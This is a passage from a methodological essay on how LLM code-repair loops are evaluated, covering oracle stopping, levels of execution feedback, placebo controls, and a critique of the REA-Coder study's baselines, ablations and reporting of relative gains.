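The released code could still differ from the paper's description. Shinn and colleagues have published logs of their programming runs, so readers can check directly what the loop did. If it ever revised a program that already passed HumanEval's tests, those tests can't have triggered its repairs.

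### When the model learns only that it was wrong

Reflexion did use an oracle to control the loop in another experiment, on HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. After each attempt, the evaluator compared the agent's answer with the correct one and returned only whether they matched. The agent could retry a failed question until it had failed three times in a row. In a version of the experiment that supplied the relevant text, GPT-4's accuracy on 100 questions rose from 68 to 80 percent.

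Shinn and colleagues describe the agent as correcting its mistakes "without access to the ground truth answer". The agent never saw the answer, but the loop used it to decide which responses to keep. Even feedback that only marks a response right or wrong can reveal the answer, as when a model is told that "yes" is wrong on a yes-or-no question.

As a control, the baseline agents also retried their failed questions, at temperature 0.7, and solved none of them, so the extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. But the 80 percent result doesn't measure how well the agent would do if it had to judge its own answers, because the agent might then have changed some of the 68 that were already right.

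Arimbur connects the low repair rate for assertion errors to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which found that models struggle to correct their reasoning without external feedback. The comparison is slightly off, because Arimbur's models did get external feedback from the scoring tests, which showed that the program was wrong. Detecting the error is often the hard part. Syntax errors and undefined names show up as soon as a program runs, but a wrong answer from a program that runs smoothly goes unnoticed until something checks it. The 45 percent repair rate on HumanEval applies to models that are told that their program is wrong. A model that had to detect the errors itself would probably repair fewer errors.

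### One repair in LiveCodeBench and ten rounds on LeetCode

LiveCodeBench's self-repair scenario is effectively oracle stopping with two attempts. Jain and colleagues score "either the single-step correct generation or the attempted repair". Only the scoring tests can establish that the first program was correct, so they must also determine which programs the model repairs. The paper's description suggests that the failing test in the feedback comes from the same set, but the paper doesn't state this outright. Problems average more than 18 tests each, so one revealed test would be a small part of the total.

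The repairs start from the same programs that the ordinary generation scenario scores, so random differences between two sets of first drafts can't affect the gain. But the design still needs a control for the second attempt, because a second try without any feedback would add 24 points under this rule on the uniform benchmark above.

In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) submitted programs to LeetCode, a website of programming problems, whose official tests both scored the programs and supplied the feedback. After a wrong answer, the model received the failing input, the expected output and its program's output, along with all its earlier attempts. It had up to ten rounds to solve each problem. They report the share of problems solved within ten rounds as ISR@10 (iterative success rate) and use Pass@1 only for single attempts.

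One problem shows how the loop reveals hidden tests. The task was to find the minimum cost of making all the numbers in a list equal. The first program returned 122 for one input, and the feedback gave the right answer, 118. The second program failed on a different input, returning 144 instead of 90, and the third passed everything. The model had fixed the program properly, by widening the set of target values that the program considers rather than writing special cases for the two inputs. But it did so with the help of two tests that an ordinary evaluation would have kept hidden.

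Feedback about slow programs was much less specific. It told the model only to make its algorithm faster. The next round's program passed more tests after about 20 percent of these failures, compared with about 35 percent of wrong answers. Zhang and Kothari suggest that slow programs are hard to fix because they need a different algorithm. The vaguer feedback could also have contributed to the lower rate.

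DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the study's 32 hardest problems in a single attempt, but 68.8 percent of them within ten rounds. Part of this gain probably comes from how Zhang and Kothari chose the problems. They took the 32 that the models had failed most often in the single-attempt experiment, and the single-attempt scores appear to come from those same runs. If a model has a 30 percent chance of solving each task and an evaluator keeps only the tasks it failed, the model's score on them is zero by construction. One fresh attempt would solve about 30 percent of those tasks, and ten attempts with an oracle would solve about 97 percent, all without feedback.

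The sampling temperature also changed, from 0.1 for DeepSeek-R1's single attempts to 0.9 in the loop, where more variety makes retries more useful. The study doesn't include a baseline of ten attempts without feedback on the same problems and with the same settings, which would separate the effect of the feedback from these other differences. Its limitations section mentions that real errors are often less clear than LeetCode's and that repeated changes may introduce new faults, but not that the feedback comes from the scoring tests.

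### When the full test suite comes first

Sometimes a complete test suite exists before the code. A team rewriting an old library in another language may already have thousands of tests that define what the new version must do. The team would run them after every attempt, give the failures to the model and accept the first version that passes. A loop with oracle stopping measures this use directly, and hiding the tests would understate the system's performance.

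Zhang and Kothari similarly argue that feedback loops in real software development typically run automatically. But Chen, Tao and colleagues point out that developers don't have such tests readily available for every task. A result from an oracle loop is weak evidence of the gains someone would get with only a description and an example or two.

The label should therefore include the number of attempts and the access to tests, as in "solved within five attempts, with the scoring tests available". ISR@10 at least gives the number of attempts, while Arimbur's "cumulative pass@1" is easier to mistake for a single-call score.

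Even in the library example, the score measures whether the system can pass the test suite. A program with a special case for every tested input would get a full score, and the team would discover the problem only when a user tried a different input.

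## What does withholding execution feedback show?

In the library example, the team gives the model every failure after each attempt. Researchers testing a new method sometimes run the tests but don't show the model the results. If the score still rises, the model can't have gained by reading error messages. But the results may still determine what the loop does next, and the method may add little once a model does get feedback.

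### Five levels of feedback

Suppose a model writes `max(xs)` when the task is to find the second-largest element, and the program fails the public test. The evaluator can decide how much of the test result to show the model.

| Level | What the model receives before its next attempt |
|---|---|
| None | The original task description again |
| Pass or fail | "The program is wrong. Please fix it." |
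| Failing input | "The program fails on [1, 2, 3]." |
| Actual and expected output | "On [1, 2, 3] the program returned 3. The right answer is 2." |
| Execution trace | The value of each variable as the program runs on [1, 2, 3] |

The levels of feedback don't have to build on one another. A trace can show every variable without showing the right answer or even that the program failed.

The term "trace" can also mislead. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a step-by-step account that the model writes itself, without seeing any real intermediate values. Such an account can help a model reason, but it contains no new information about what the program did.

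### The bit that remains

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information. If a share $r$ of programs pass, the average is

$$H(r) = -r\log_2 r-(1-r)\log_2(1-r)$$

which is 1 bit when half of them pass and 0.47 bits when 90 percent do. A loop that continues only after a public-test failure uses this information in every round, even if the model never sees a message.

A ten-round loop that stops at the first pass can end in only eleven ways (a first pass in any of the ten rounds, or no pass), so its outcome carries less than 3.5 bits of information per task. The effect on the score can still be large. On the uniform benchmark described earlier, ten attempts under this rule roughly doubled the score, even though the model received no messages.

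The pass/fail bit protects passing programs from further changes and gives failing ones another attempt. If the conversation still contains the earlier program, the model may also guess from being asked again that the program was wrong. To remove the bit entirely, an evaluator has to fix the number of rounds in advance and ignore the tests when choosing which program to submit, as Silva and Perera did with DryRUN.

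Chen, Lin and colleagues ran experiments that make it possible to estimate how much a pass/fail verdict from tests helps the model. Their method, Self-Debug, gives the model a few worked examples of debugging and then lets it revise its program for up to ten turns. The simplest feedback is one sentence on whether the program is right. The team tried this with verdicts from unit tests, and again without running any code, so that the model had to judge for itself. They also tried a fuller message that included the failed test and the program's actual result.

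The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on MBPP and on TransCoder, a set of C++ functions to translate into Python.

| Model and benchmark | First program | No execution | Tests run, verdict only | Tests run, failure shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, TransCoder | 80.4 | 83.4 | 89.3 | 91.6 |
| GPT-3.5, TransCoder | 89.1 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 92.7 |
| GPT-4, TransCoder | 77.3 | 78.2 | 80.9 | 88.8 |
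| Codex, MBPP | 61.4 | 57.6 | 68.2 | 69.4 |
| GPT-3.5, MBPP | 67.6 | 68.2 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4, MBPP | 72.8 | 76.0 | 78.8 | 80.6 |

Running the tests and passing on only the verdict added 2.5 to 10.6 points compared with not running them. Showing the failure details added another 1.1 to 7.9 points. The verdict added more than the details in five of the six rows, so an evaluator who hid the details but still used the tests to decide when to stop would have kept most of the benefit of execution.

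Execution feedback can protect correct programs from harmful revisions. Without it, Codex's final score on MBPP was 3.8 points below that of its own first programs, so it must have broken more correct programs than it repaired.

GPT-4 on TransCoder is the exception, and one of the paper's examples suggests why. In C++, dividing one integer by another drops the remainder, while Python's `/` keeps the fraction. A translated function returned 1.8 where the test expected 1. Feedback that only marks the translation as wrong leaves out the value that makes the problem obvious.

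These are old models, and the two benchmarks used tests differently. On TransCoder, the same ten tests guided the repairs and scored the result, which is oracle stopping. On MBPP, the model saw only one of the three tests.

### Why withhold the messages at all?

Withholding execution feedback messages, as Li, Zhang and colleagues did with REA-Coder, rules them out as the source of a gain. It also prevents a model from copying expected outputs from them, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether two systems' messages are equally informative.

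In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to repair 50 Java programs with logical errors. It fixed 41 when given the test output and 43 when told only that the code was wrong, a difference well within chance. The tests mostly checked whether some expression was true, and the researchers suggest that the test output therefore gave the model little guidance. The condition called test feedback may have given the model hardly more information than pass or fail.

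The main limit of experiments that withhold execution feedback is that developers normally have it. Someone whose program crashes sees the error, and a coding agent usually runs the tests and reads the output. A method that helps only without this information would be useful where nobody can run the code, but that is a much narrower claim than most researchers want to make.

### A two-by-two example

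Suppose a team tests its method with and without feedback and gets these invented scores:

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the method | 50% | 65% |
| With the method | 60% | 66% |

The method adds 10 points without execution feedback and 1 point with it. Both measurements would be correct, but a team that tested only without feedback would report a substantial gain, while a team that tested only with feedback would probably give up on the method.

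The difference between the two effects is called the interaction:

$$(66-65)-(60-50)=-9 \text{ points}$$

We would expect a negative interaction if the method and the feedback fix the same mistakes. On 100 tasks, the method alone adds 10 solved tasks and feedback alone adds 15, but together they add only 16. If neither spoils a program that would have been correct, and the combination solves only the tasks that at least one of them could solve, then either one alone could fix 9 of the 16 tasks. For example, restating the task might catch the same misreading that the feedback "the right answer is 2" would expose.

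The interaction can also be in the opposite direction. *RLEF* includes a two-by-two comparison in which the method is reinforcement learning on conversations with feedback. It reports the percentage of CodeContests test problems solved with three independent programs, and with up to three programs in one conversation that includes test results.

| Llama 3.1 model | Independent programs | Conversation with feedback |
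|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| 8B, after training | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| 70B, before training | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| 70B, after training | 30.3 | 40.1 |

For the 8B model, training cost 2.1 points without feedback and gained 5.5 points with it. A test that withheld feedback would have made the training look harmful. For the 70B model, training helped in both columns, but by 4.1 points in one and 12.7 in the other. (The conversation also shows the model its earlier programs, so the columns differ in more than the test results.)

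Interactions are harder to measure than simple gains because they combine the error in four scores. With 165 tasks and solve rates near 60 percent, each score has a standard error of about 3.8 points. If the four scores are independent, the interaction's standard error is twice that, so the interaction would have to reach about 15 points to be significant at the 5 percent level. With 500 tasks, the threshold falls to about 9 points. Comparing the systems task by task would help, but a small benchmark could still easily miss an interaction as large as the one in the invented example.

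### Does more detail help?

*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of feedback on 572 faulty programs. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, had one attempt to repair each program. Because every program was faulty, even the least informative feedback correctly indicated that the program was wrong, and the models could not break a working program.

| Feedback | What the model received | Repaired |
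|---|---|---|
| Mixed | The expert, test, minimal and compiler feedback together | 63.6% |
| LLM-Expert | Advice from a model that had seen the correct program | 62.9% |
| Test | Failing tests and expected results | 57.9% |
| Minimal | A sentence saying that the code was wrong | 53.1% |
| Compiler | Warnings from pylint, which inspects code without running it | 49.2% |
| LLM-Skilled | Advice from a model that had not seen the correct program | 48.8% |

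Scores were 4.8 points higher with test results than with the bare sentence. Pylint's warnings and the uninformed advice led to lower scores than the bare sentence, so extra text can hurt performance. The advice in the top two rows drew on the correct answer, which a real system wouldn't have.

Lalonde and colleagues repeated part of an earlier version of this study on 394 tasks. GPT-4o scored 2.9 points higher with test results than with the bare sentence, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.1 points higher. GPT-4o's gain came from CoderEval, a set of tasks from real projects, where it scored 42.1 percent with test results and 35.7 percent with the bare sentence. On HumanEval, it scored 0.6 points higher with the bare sentence, a difference of one task.

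The details also seem to help more over several rounds of repair. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues allowed up to three repairs. Averaged over the 15 combinations of model and task source, test results led the bare sentence by 4.6 points after one repair and by 7.4 after three. This may overstate what public tests could do, because the same tests supplied the feedback and scored the repairs.

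All of this assumes accurate feedback. Chen, Tao and colleagues studied what happens when feedback is often wrong by having four models write ten tests per task and use them to debug. GPT-4o wrote the correct expected output in 89.8 percent of its HumanEval tests, but only 59.1 percent of its test sets had no wrong outputs.

The researchers distinguished "post-execution" debugging, which uses a test's result, from "in-execution" debugging, which uses the program's behavior as it runs. In the post-execution conditions, the model received either a verdict or the full details of a failed test. In the in-execution condition, it received a test input and the actual values of the variables at each stage, but no verdict or expected output. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench after two rounds.

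| Model | First program | Verdict | Failure details | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.1 | 71.1 | 70.0 | 71.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.9 | 72.9 | 68.0 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 58.4 | 55.2 | 52.9 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.7 | 61.3 | 58.9 | 63.6 |

Of the three kinds of feedback, failure details gave the worst result for every model. When the expected output is wrong, a model that changes a correct program to match it will break the program. With only a verdict, the model is still free to keep its answer. Traces avoid this problem because they record only what the program did.

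The gain from traces over the first programs is much less certain. After two rounds, traces had helped two models and slightly hurt the other two. The largest average gain was 1.6 points, measured in single runs at temperature 0. Traces also weren't always the most helpful feedback. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gained 3.1 points from verdicts and 1.6 from traces.

That exception makes sense given how often the verdicts were right. On LiveCodeBench's easy problems, GPT-4o's first program was correct 89.3 percent of the time, but its own tests rejected most of those correct programs, and 87 percent of failing verdicts were wrong. On the hard problems, where almost every program was incorrect, only 6 percent of failing verdicts were wrong. How useful a pass/fail verdict is therefore depends heavily on its source and the difficulty of the task.

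### Two ways to revise the same program

*Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) compares Self-Debug, which uses execution feedback, with Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own program without running it. Both methods revise the same first program once, so differences in the starting program can't explain a difference in their results. The comparison covers seven models on three Python benchmarks, giving 21 model-benchmark pairs.

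| | Self-Debug | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a gain | 16 | 4 |
| Pairs with no change | 5 | 1 |
| Pairs with a loss | 0 | 16 |
| Largest change | +9.57 points | −8.07 points |

This is strong evidence that asking a model to reconsider its code isn't enough to improve the code. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* likewise found that Self-Refine didn't reliably improve correctness on LiveCodeBench.

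Self-Debug rarely damaged a correct program, while Self-Refine often broke more programs than it fixed. This difference is weaker evidence that models benefit from reading error messages, because a loop that leaves passing programs alone would produce much the same pattern even if its messages were useless.

A third condition would separate the two explanations by applying Self-Refine only to the programs that fail the tests, without showing the model why they failed. If this did as well as Self-Debug, the benefit would come from knowing which programs to revise.

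The study also found that feedback helped only when the model responded to the failure with an effective revision. Self-Refine used more tokens and usually left the code worse.

### Replacing feedback with something irrelevant

Deleting a message to test whether it matters often changes other things too. The prompt gets shorter, the model may no longer know that its program failed, and the loop may change. In one experiment, *RLEF* trained the 8B model without test messages, and the model scored 10.9 percent on the CodeContests test problems instead of 16.0. But this model always wrote three programs, even if an earlier one had passed the public tests, so the 5.1-point difference combines the loss of the messages with the loss of early stopping.

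*Beyond Code Pairs* (2025) removed execution feedback from the dialogues used to train a model to translate Fortran into C++. The share of translations that passed their unit tests fell only slightly, from 74.10 to 73.93 percent. This suggests that the model had learned little from the feedback in training, but it doesn't show whether a model can use feedback on its own program.

A better control keeps the message but makes its content irrelevant. In another experiment, *RLEF* ran a wrong solution to an unrelated problem on that problem's public tests and showed the model the resulting errors. The loop still stopped when the model's own program passed the real public tests. The turn limit and message format also stayed the same, so the experiment removed only the link between the message and the model's program.

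When the trained models received irrelevant messages instead of execution feedback, their Pass@1 fell, and the gap between the two conditions widened as the turn limit rose. Pass@10 dropped only slightly. The team interprets this to mean that the models still produced varied programs, so ten conversations often included a correct one, but could no longer reliably repair a particular program. The gain came partly from the extra turns and otherwise from the content of the messages.

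However, an irrelevant error message may lead the model to try to fix a fault that doesn't exist, especially if it was trained to rely on such messages. If so, the gap between real and random feedback includes the harm done by random feedback as well as the benefit of real feedback.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* used a milder placebo, which replaced the failed tests with general advice but kept the same number of bullet points and the same program above them. The experiment used three very small models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) and 290 cases in which none of a model's eight earlier programs had passed the public tests. In each condition, the model could write four new programs, and a case counted as solved if any of them passed both the public and hidden tests.

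| What the model received besides the task | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Failed program and failed tests | 26 |
| A request for a corrected, different solution | 23 |
| Failed tests only | 15 |
| Failed program and placebo advice | 11 |
| Failed program only | 8 |

Real test results beat the placebo by 15 cases, so their content seems to have mattered. But they only raised performance to the level of drawing new programs from the task description. Seeing the failed program apparently made these models worse, and the test results offset that. A study would therefore have found a benefit from feedback if it compared only against the placebo, but not if it compared only against fresh programs.

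The sentence telling these models that their solution had failed (third row) made no detectable difference on its own.

The placebo result is fragile. In a second sample of 60 cases, the placebo did slightly better. In later experiments on cases where an earlier program had come close to passing, even execution traces did no better than a placebo. Results from models this small are also a poor guide to how a frontier model would use the same information.

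*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes a placebo that looks even more like real feedback. The models in this paper write tests, and their feedback is a list of their earlier inputs and the faults each one caught. The placebo keeps the template, the number of rounds and the length of the history, but randomly reassigns the inputs and faults. An equivalent for code generation would be to shuffle the failed tests among a model's earlier programs. Every line would still look plausible, and nothing in the message would seem to come from a different problem.

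### When the baseline was built to use feedback

Withholding execution feedback from every system can make a comparison unfair, because some methods, such as Self-Debug, are designed to use it. With GPT-4 on TransCoder, the version of Self-Debug that explains its code line by line solved 90.4 percent of tasks when it could run the tests and 78.0 percent when it couldn't. Generating a single program without Self-Debug solved 77.3 percent, so the method's gain fell from 13.1 percentage points to 0.7 without execution.

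A hypothetical new method that scored 82 percent on the same tasks without feedback would appear to beat Self-Debug by 4 points if Self-Debug also ran without feedback, but would trail it by more than 8 points if Self-Debug ran with feedback, as its designers intended. We couldn't tell from either comparison how the new method would score with feedback, which might be anything from 82 percent to well above 90.

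The 4-point lead would be a fair result for someone who can't run the code, as long as the paper states that restriction and doesn't call the baseline without feedback simply "Self-Debug". For anyone else, the paper should also report the baseline with feedback. If the new method can use feedback too, it should get the same messages from the same tests. If it can't, removing feedback from the baseline hides that limitation.

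## What do one study's gains show once these choices are separated?

REA-Coder, which Li, Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026, scored higher than eight other methods on every combination of four models and five benchmarks. The paper also reports scores for REA-Coder's first program and for versions of the method with parts removed, so readers can work out roughly where the gain came from.

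### The checklist and the masked check

REA-Coder is based on the idea that models often misread a task before they write any code, and that better planning or debugging can't fix a program written for the wrong task. The model first writes up to 20 questions about the task, with reference answers, on set topics such as the program's purpose and what the examples show. It then answers the questions from the task description and compares its answers with the reference answers. Where they differ, it adds a clarification to the description without changing the original text. It writes its program from this longer version.

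In the task of finding the second-largest value, one question might be whether repeated values count separately. If the model answers yes and the reference answer is no, a sentence about duplicates is added to the description.

If the program fails a public test, the model hides key phrases in the description and tries to fill them in by reading the program. Suppose the program is `max(xs)` and the hidden phrase is "second-largest distinct". The model fills in "largest", which doesn't match. The mismatch becomes a new question for the checklist, and the process starts again. In one real case, a task required three numbers in a fixed order. The model swapped the last two despite the checklist, but the masked check exposed the mistake and the next program was correct.

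This design has two weak points. First, the same model writes the reference answers and answers the questions, so a consistent misreading will appear in both and go unnoticed. A few hand-written examples guide the reference answers, which may help. Second, the masked check runs only after a public test fails. In the second-largest task, `sorted(xs)[-2]` passes the public test, so REA-Coder would submit it unchecked, even though the masked check is meant to catch errors like a missing "distinct".

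### The protocol

The four models are DeepSeek-v3.2, Qwen3-Coder (a 30-billion-parameter version), GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash. There are five benchmarks. One has 300 problems from APPS, and another has 300 from xCodeEval, a collection of contest problems. Two use the same 165 CodeContests problems, one with the original hidden tests ("CodeContests-raw") and the other with the expanded tests. The fifth is LiveCodeBench-Lite, whose scores imply 175 problems.

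The loop runs for at most ten rounds and ends early if a program passes every public test, but the model never sees the test results. The sampling temperature is 0 for code and 0.2 for the other steps. Only hidden tests count toward the score, so the loop does not use oracle stopping as long as the public and hidden tests are separate.

It isn't clear where Li, Zhang and colleagues got their public tests for APPS. They follow Tian and Chen (2025), *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation*, in using 300 APPS problems. Tian and Chen couldn't run the examples in the problem descriptions, so they used three of each problem's private tests as public tests and removed them from the scoring. Li, Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they did the same.

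### How much of the gain comes before the loop?

The table gives Pass@1 in percent. The last row averages the paper's results for all 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

| | Zero-shot | REA-Coder's first program | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 on APPS | 66.00 | 73.00 | 81.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder on APPS | 16.00 | 49.67 | 66.67 |
| All 20 combinations | 45.6 | 58.2 | 66.6 |

On average, 12.6 of the 21 points come from the first program and 8.4 from the loop. No test was used to select the first program, so extra attempts can't explain its 12.6 points. Reporting the first program's score separately was a good decision, and many papers on refinement loops don't do it.

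Zero-shot is a weak comparison for the first program, though, because the model writes code without reasoning first. Two of the other baselines also produce a single program without running tests, but they have the model reason before it writes code. In SCoT, the model outlines its solution using sequences, branches and loops. *Intention Chain-of-Thought Prompting with Dynamic Routing for Code Generation* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes ICoT, in which the model writes down the input and output requirements, the main idea of the algorithm and its running time.

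REA-Coder's first program beat the best of zero-shot, SCoT and ICoT in all 20 combinations, by an average of 5.6 points. That margin is less than half its lead over zero-shot alone, but it's probably a better estimate of what the checklist adds to ordinary reasoning.

Some of REA-Coder's gain may come from something other than correcting misunderstandings of the task. In the paper's opening example, the zero-shot program left out a required loop and took too long because it subtracted numbers one step at a time. In later rounds, REA-Coder's clarifications included advice to use the Euclidean algorithm, which is a way to solve the task rather than an explanation of what the task is. Planning also accounted for most of DryRUN's gain on hard problems, so a plan of similar length would be a useful control.

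### The ablations leave out one combination

Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested two other versions of REA-Coder, one without the checklist and one without the masked check. Both kept the ten-round loop. The table gives the average Pass@1 over all 20 combinations.

| Inside the loop | No checklist | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| No masked check | Not reported | 61.8% |
| Masked check | 63.2% | 66.6% |

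The checklist adds 3.3 points when the masked check is present, and the masked check adds 4.8 points when the checklist is present. Every version compared could retry, so the ability to retry doesn't explain these differences.

The missing result is the retry baseline, which would show how much the loop achieves without either step. If the effects of the two steps added up, this baseline would score about 58.5 percent, slightly more than REA-Coder's first program. The real figure is probably lower, because the two steps are likely to fix some of the same mistakes.

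The DeepSeek-v3.2 results on APPS show signs of such an overlap. The first program, written with the checklist, scored 7 points above zero-shot. But removing the checklist from the full system lowered the score by only 0.34 points, or one problem in 300.

The 4.8 points from the masked check may also come partly from greater variety among the programs. At temperature 0, the model will usually write the same program again unless the prompt changes. The masked check changes the prompt by adding new questions. Without it, more of the ten rounds may have produced near copies. A retry baseline would therefore need a higher temperature to be a fair test.

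On CodeContests, the loop added an average of 13.3 points to the first program's score with the original hidden tests and 9.9 points with the expanded tests. The gain was smaller with the expanded tests for all four models. We would expect this if some of the programs that the loop accepted were false positives that the original hidden tests also missed. By contrast, the first program's average lead over zero-shot rose from 8.9 points with the original tests to 10.1 with the expanded ones.

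### Did the baselines follow the same rules?

Five of the eight baselines revise something after a first attempt. Olausson and colleagues compared one of them, Self-Repair, with fresh sampling. Specine, from Tian and Chen, adds clarifications to the task description, much as REA-Coder does. *Fixing Large Language Models' Specification Misunderstanding for Better Code Generation* (Tian, Chen and Zhang, 2023) introduced μFix, which corrects the model's account of the task before and after coding. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) describes SpecFix, which rewrites ambiguous descriptions. *Self-collaboration Code Generation via ChatGPT* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes Self-Collaboration, in which one model takes the roles of analyst, coder and tester.

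The table shows how each method worked in its original paper.

| Method | What ends the process early | What the model receives after a failure | Default limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Collaboration | The model, as tester, finds no problems | Its own test report, written without running the code | A set number of exchanges |
| Self-Repair | A program passes the full test suite | An error message or a failing input | Varied by experiment |
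| μFix | A program passes the tests in the description | Test results and a summary of what the code does | One correction before coding and one after |
| SpecFix | All 20 sampled programs behave alike and pass the examples | A failed example, if no sampled program passes them all | Three rounds |
| Specine | A program passes the public tests and the model's own tests | A clarified description, without error messages | Ten rounds |
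| REA-Coder | A program passes the public tests | A clarified description, without error messages | Ten rounds |

SpecFix also differs in what it submits. It returns a revised description, and the model writes a new program from it, so no test selects the final code.

Li, Zhang and colleagues varied the limit from one to ten rounds for Self-Collaboration, Self-Repair, μFix and Specine, but not for SpecFix. They say they used public tests only to decide when to stop and left out execution feedback. They don't say whether this also applied to the baselines. If it did, Self-Repair and μFix ran without information they were designed to use. If it didn't, those two had more information than REA-Coder and still scored lower, which would make REA-Coder's result more impressive.

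With GPT-5-mini on CodeContests-raw, Self-Repair solved 21 fewer problems than zero-shot (49.09 percent versus 61.82 percent). A loop that began with the zero-shot program and revised it only after a public-test failure would rarely lose a correct solution, so Self-Repair probably started from a different prompt or handled passing programs differently.

The methods also used very different amounts of computation. With DeepSeek-v3.2, REA-Coder used 9.74 million tokens on average, compared with 1.45 million for Self-Repair and 0.37 million for zero-shot. With REA-Coder's token budget, a retry baseline could generate about 26 zero-shot programs per task, and even more on hard tasks if it stopped early on easy ones.

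Using more tokens doesn't guarantee a higher score. SpecFix used more tokens than REA-Coder with all four models and scored lower on every benchmark. Specine is the competitor closest to REA-Coder in design, and the paper calls their token use comparable. That seems fair for GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash. With the other two models, including DeepSeek-v3.2, where Specine used 5.48 million tokens, REA-Coder used about twice as many as Specine.

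### A gain of 30 percent or 11 points

The paper's summary gives average improvements of 7.93, 30.25, 26.75, 8.59 and 8.64 percent on the five benchmarks. These are relative gains over the best baseline, which means that the increase is divided by the baseline's score. The largest comes from CodeContests-raw:

| Model | Best baseline | REA-Coder | Relative gain | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
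|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 53.94% | 67.27% | 24.71% | 13.3 | 29% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 23.03% | 40.61% | 76.34% | 17.6 | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.06% | 73.33% | 11.01% | 7.3 | 21% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 74.55% | 81.21% | 8.93% | 6.7 | 26% |
| Average | 54.4% | 65.6% | 30.25% | 11.2 | 25% |

REA-Coder solved about 11 more problems per 100 than the best baseline. That is a large gain, but a reader who saw only "30.25%" could easily think it was larger. That figure is an average of relative gains, and Qwen3-Coder accounts for 63 percent of their total because its baseline score was so low. Dividing the average gain in points by the average baseline score gives about 21 percent.

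The finding that REA-Coder helps weaker models more also depends on the measure. Its relative gain with Qwen3-Coder is more than eight times that with Gemini-3-Flash, but it removed a slightly larger share of the best baseline's failures with Gemini-3-Flash.

In percentage points, the average leads on the five benchmarks are 5.2, 11.2, 8.9, 5.0 and 4.0. The 8.64 percent for LiveCodeBench-Lite is also slightly too high, because for Qwen3-Coder the paper compares REA-Coder with a score of 33.14 percent, although Self-Repair scored 33.71. Using 33.71 instead lowers the average to about 8.2 percent.

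Low baselines raise the relative gains even more in the first-program results. Qwen3-Coder's first program improved on zero-shot by 210.44 percent on APPS and 344.67 percent on xCodeEval, but the gains in percentage points were nearly identical, at 33.67 and 33.33.

### Why did Qwen3-Coder start at 16 percent?

One possibility is that zero-shot prompting often produced output that the evaluation couldn't run, such as code mixed with explanation. This is a conjecture, because Li, Zhang and colleagues don't report how many zero-shot programs failed for this reason.

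Results in other papers make this plausible. Tian and Chen measured 19.67 percent for zero-shot prompting with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, an older and smaller model, also on 300 APPS problems. They used a tool that removes explanatory text from the model's output, and Li, Zhang and colleagues don't mention using one. *Multi-LCB* (2026) reports 44.5 percent for the same version of Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench tasks in Python. In the REA-Coder study, zero-shot prompting scored 16.57 percent and the full system scored 38.29 percent. The problems may differ in both comparisons, so neither is conclusive.

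Zero-shot scores can change this much with the setup. Li, Huang and colleagues measured 45.95 percent on HumanEval for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B without examples, and 72.68 percent with three worked examples in the prompt. Tian and colleagues had measured 76.22 percent for the same model without examples, after cleaning its output.

The CodeContests results are also evidence against a simple formatting explanation. Qwen3-Coder's first program scored only 3 points above zero-shot on that benchmark, compared with 33 points on xCodeEval. Both benchmarks contain problems from the contest site Codeforces, so a general formatting fault should have affected both.

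Without Qwen3-Coder's results on APPS and xCodeEval, the average gain from zero-shot to first program falls from 12.6 to 10.3 points. The checklist therefore still shows a benefit without those two scores, though its most striking examples come from them.

### Does one round beat every baseline?

Li, Zhang and colleagues write that REA-Coder outperforms all the baselines even with a limit of one iteration. But DeepSeek-v3.2's first program scored 73.00 percent on APPS, below the 74.33 percent scored by Specine, one of the baselines. Across all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the first program beat the best baseline's full score in three, tied it in two and fell below it in 15.

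The paper's first iteration appears to be the first program alone, although an iteration could also include more, such as a masked check and a second attempt. The paper reports an average relative improvement of 19.80 percent between the first and tenth iterations. Averaging the relative gains from the first program to the full system over the 20 combinations gives the same figure.

The claim could still be true if the baselines were also limited to one round, as they seem to be in the paper's comparison of different limits. That comparison would fairly test the methods' early performance, but it wouldn't show that one round of REA-Coder beats ten rounds of Specine.

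### Which claims does the evidence support?

The evidence that REA-Coder outperformed these baselines, as the team ran them, is strong. It beat the best of the eight baselines in each of the 20 combinations. Some of the leads are too small to mean much. Five are below 3 points, and the lead on APPS with Gemini-3-Flash is 1.4 points, or about four problems.

The team ran each experiment three times and reports averages, but 175 of the 180 scores in the main comparison correspond to a whole number of solved problems. Averages of three differing runs would usually fall between whole numbers, so either the runs agreed almost perfectly or the table shows something other than averages. The paper also reports a p-value below 0.05 without naming the test or the comparison.

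The checklist very probably improves the first program. The comparison with SCoT and ICoT supports this and doesn't depend on retries, but it doesn't show whether the improvement comes from correcting misunderstandings or from more planning.

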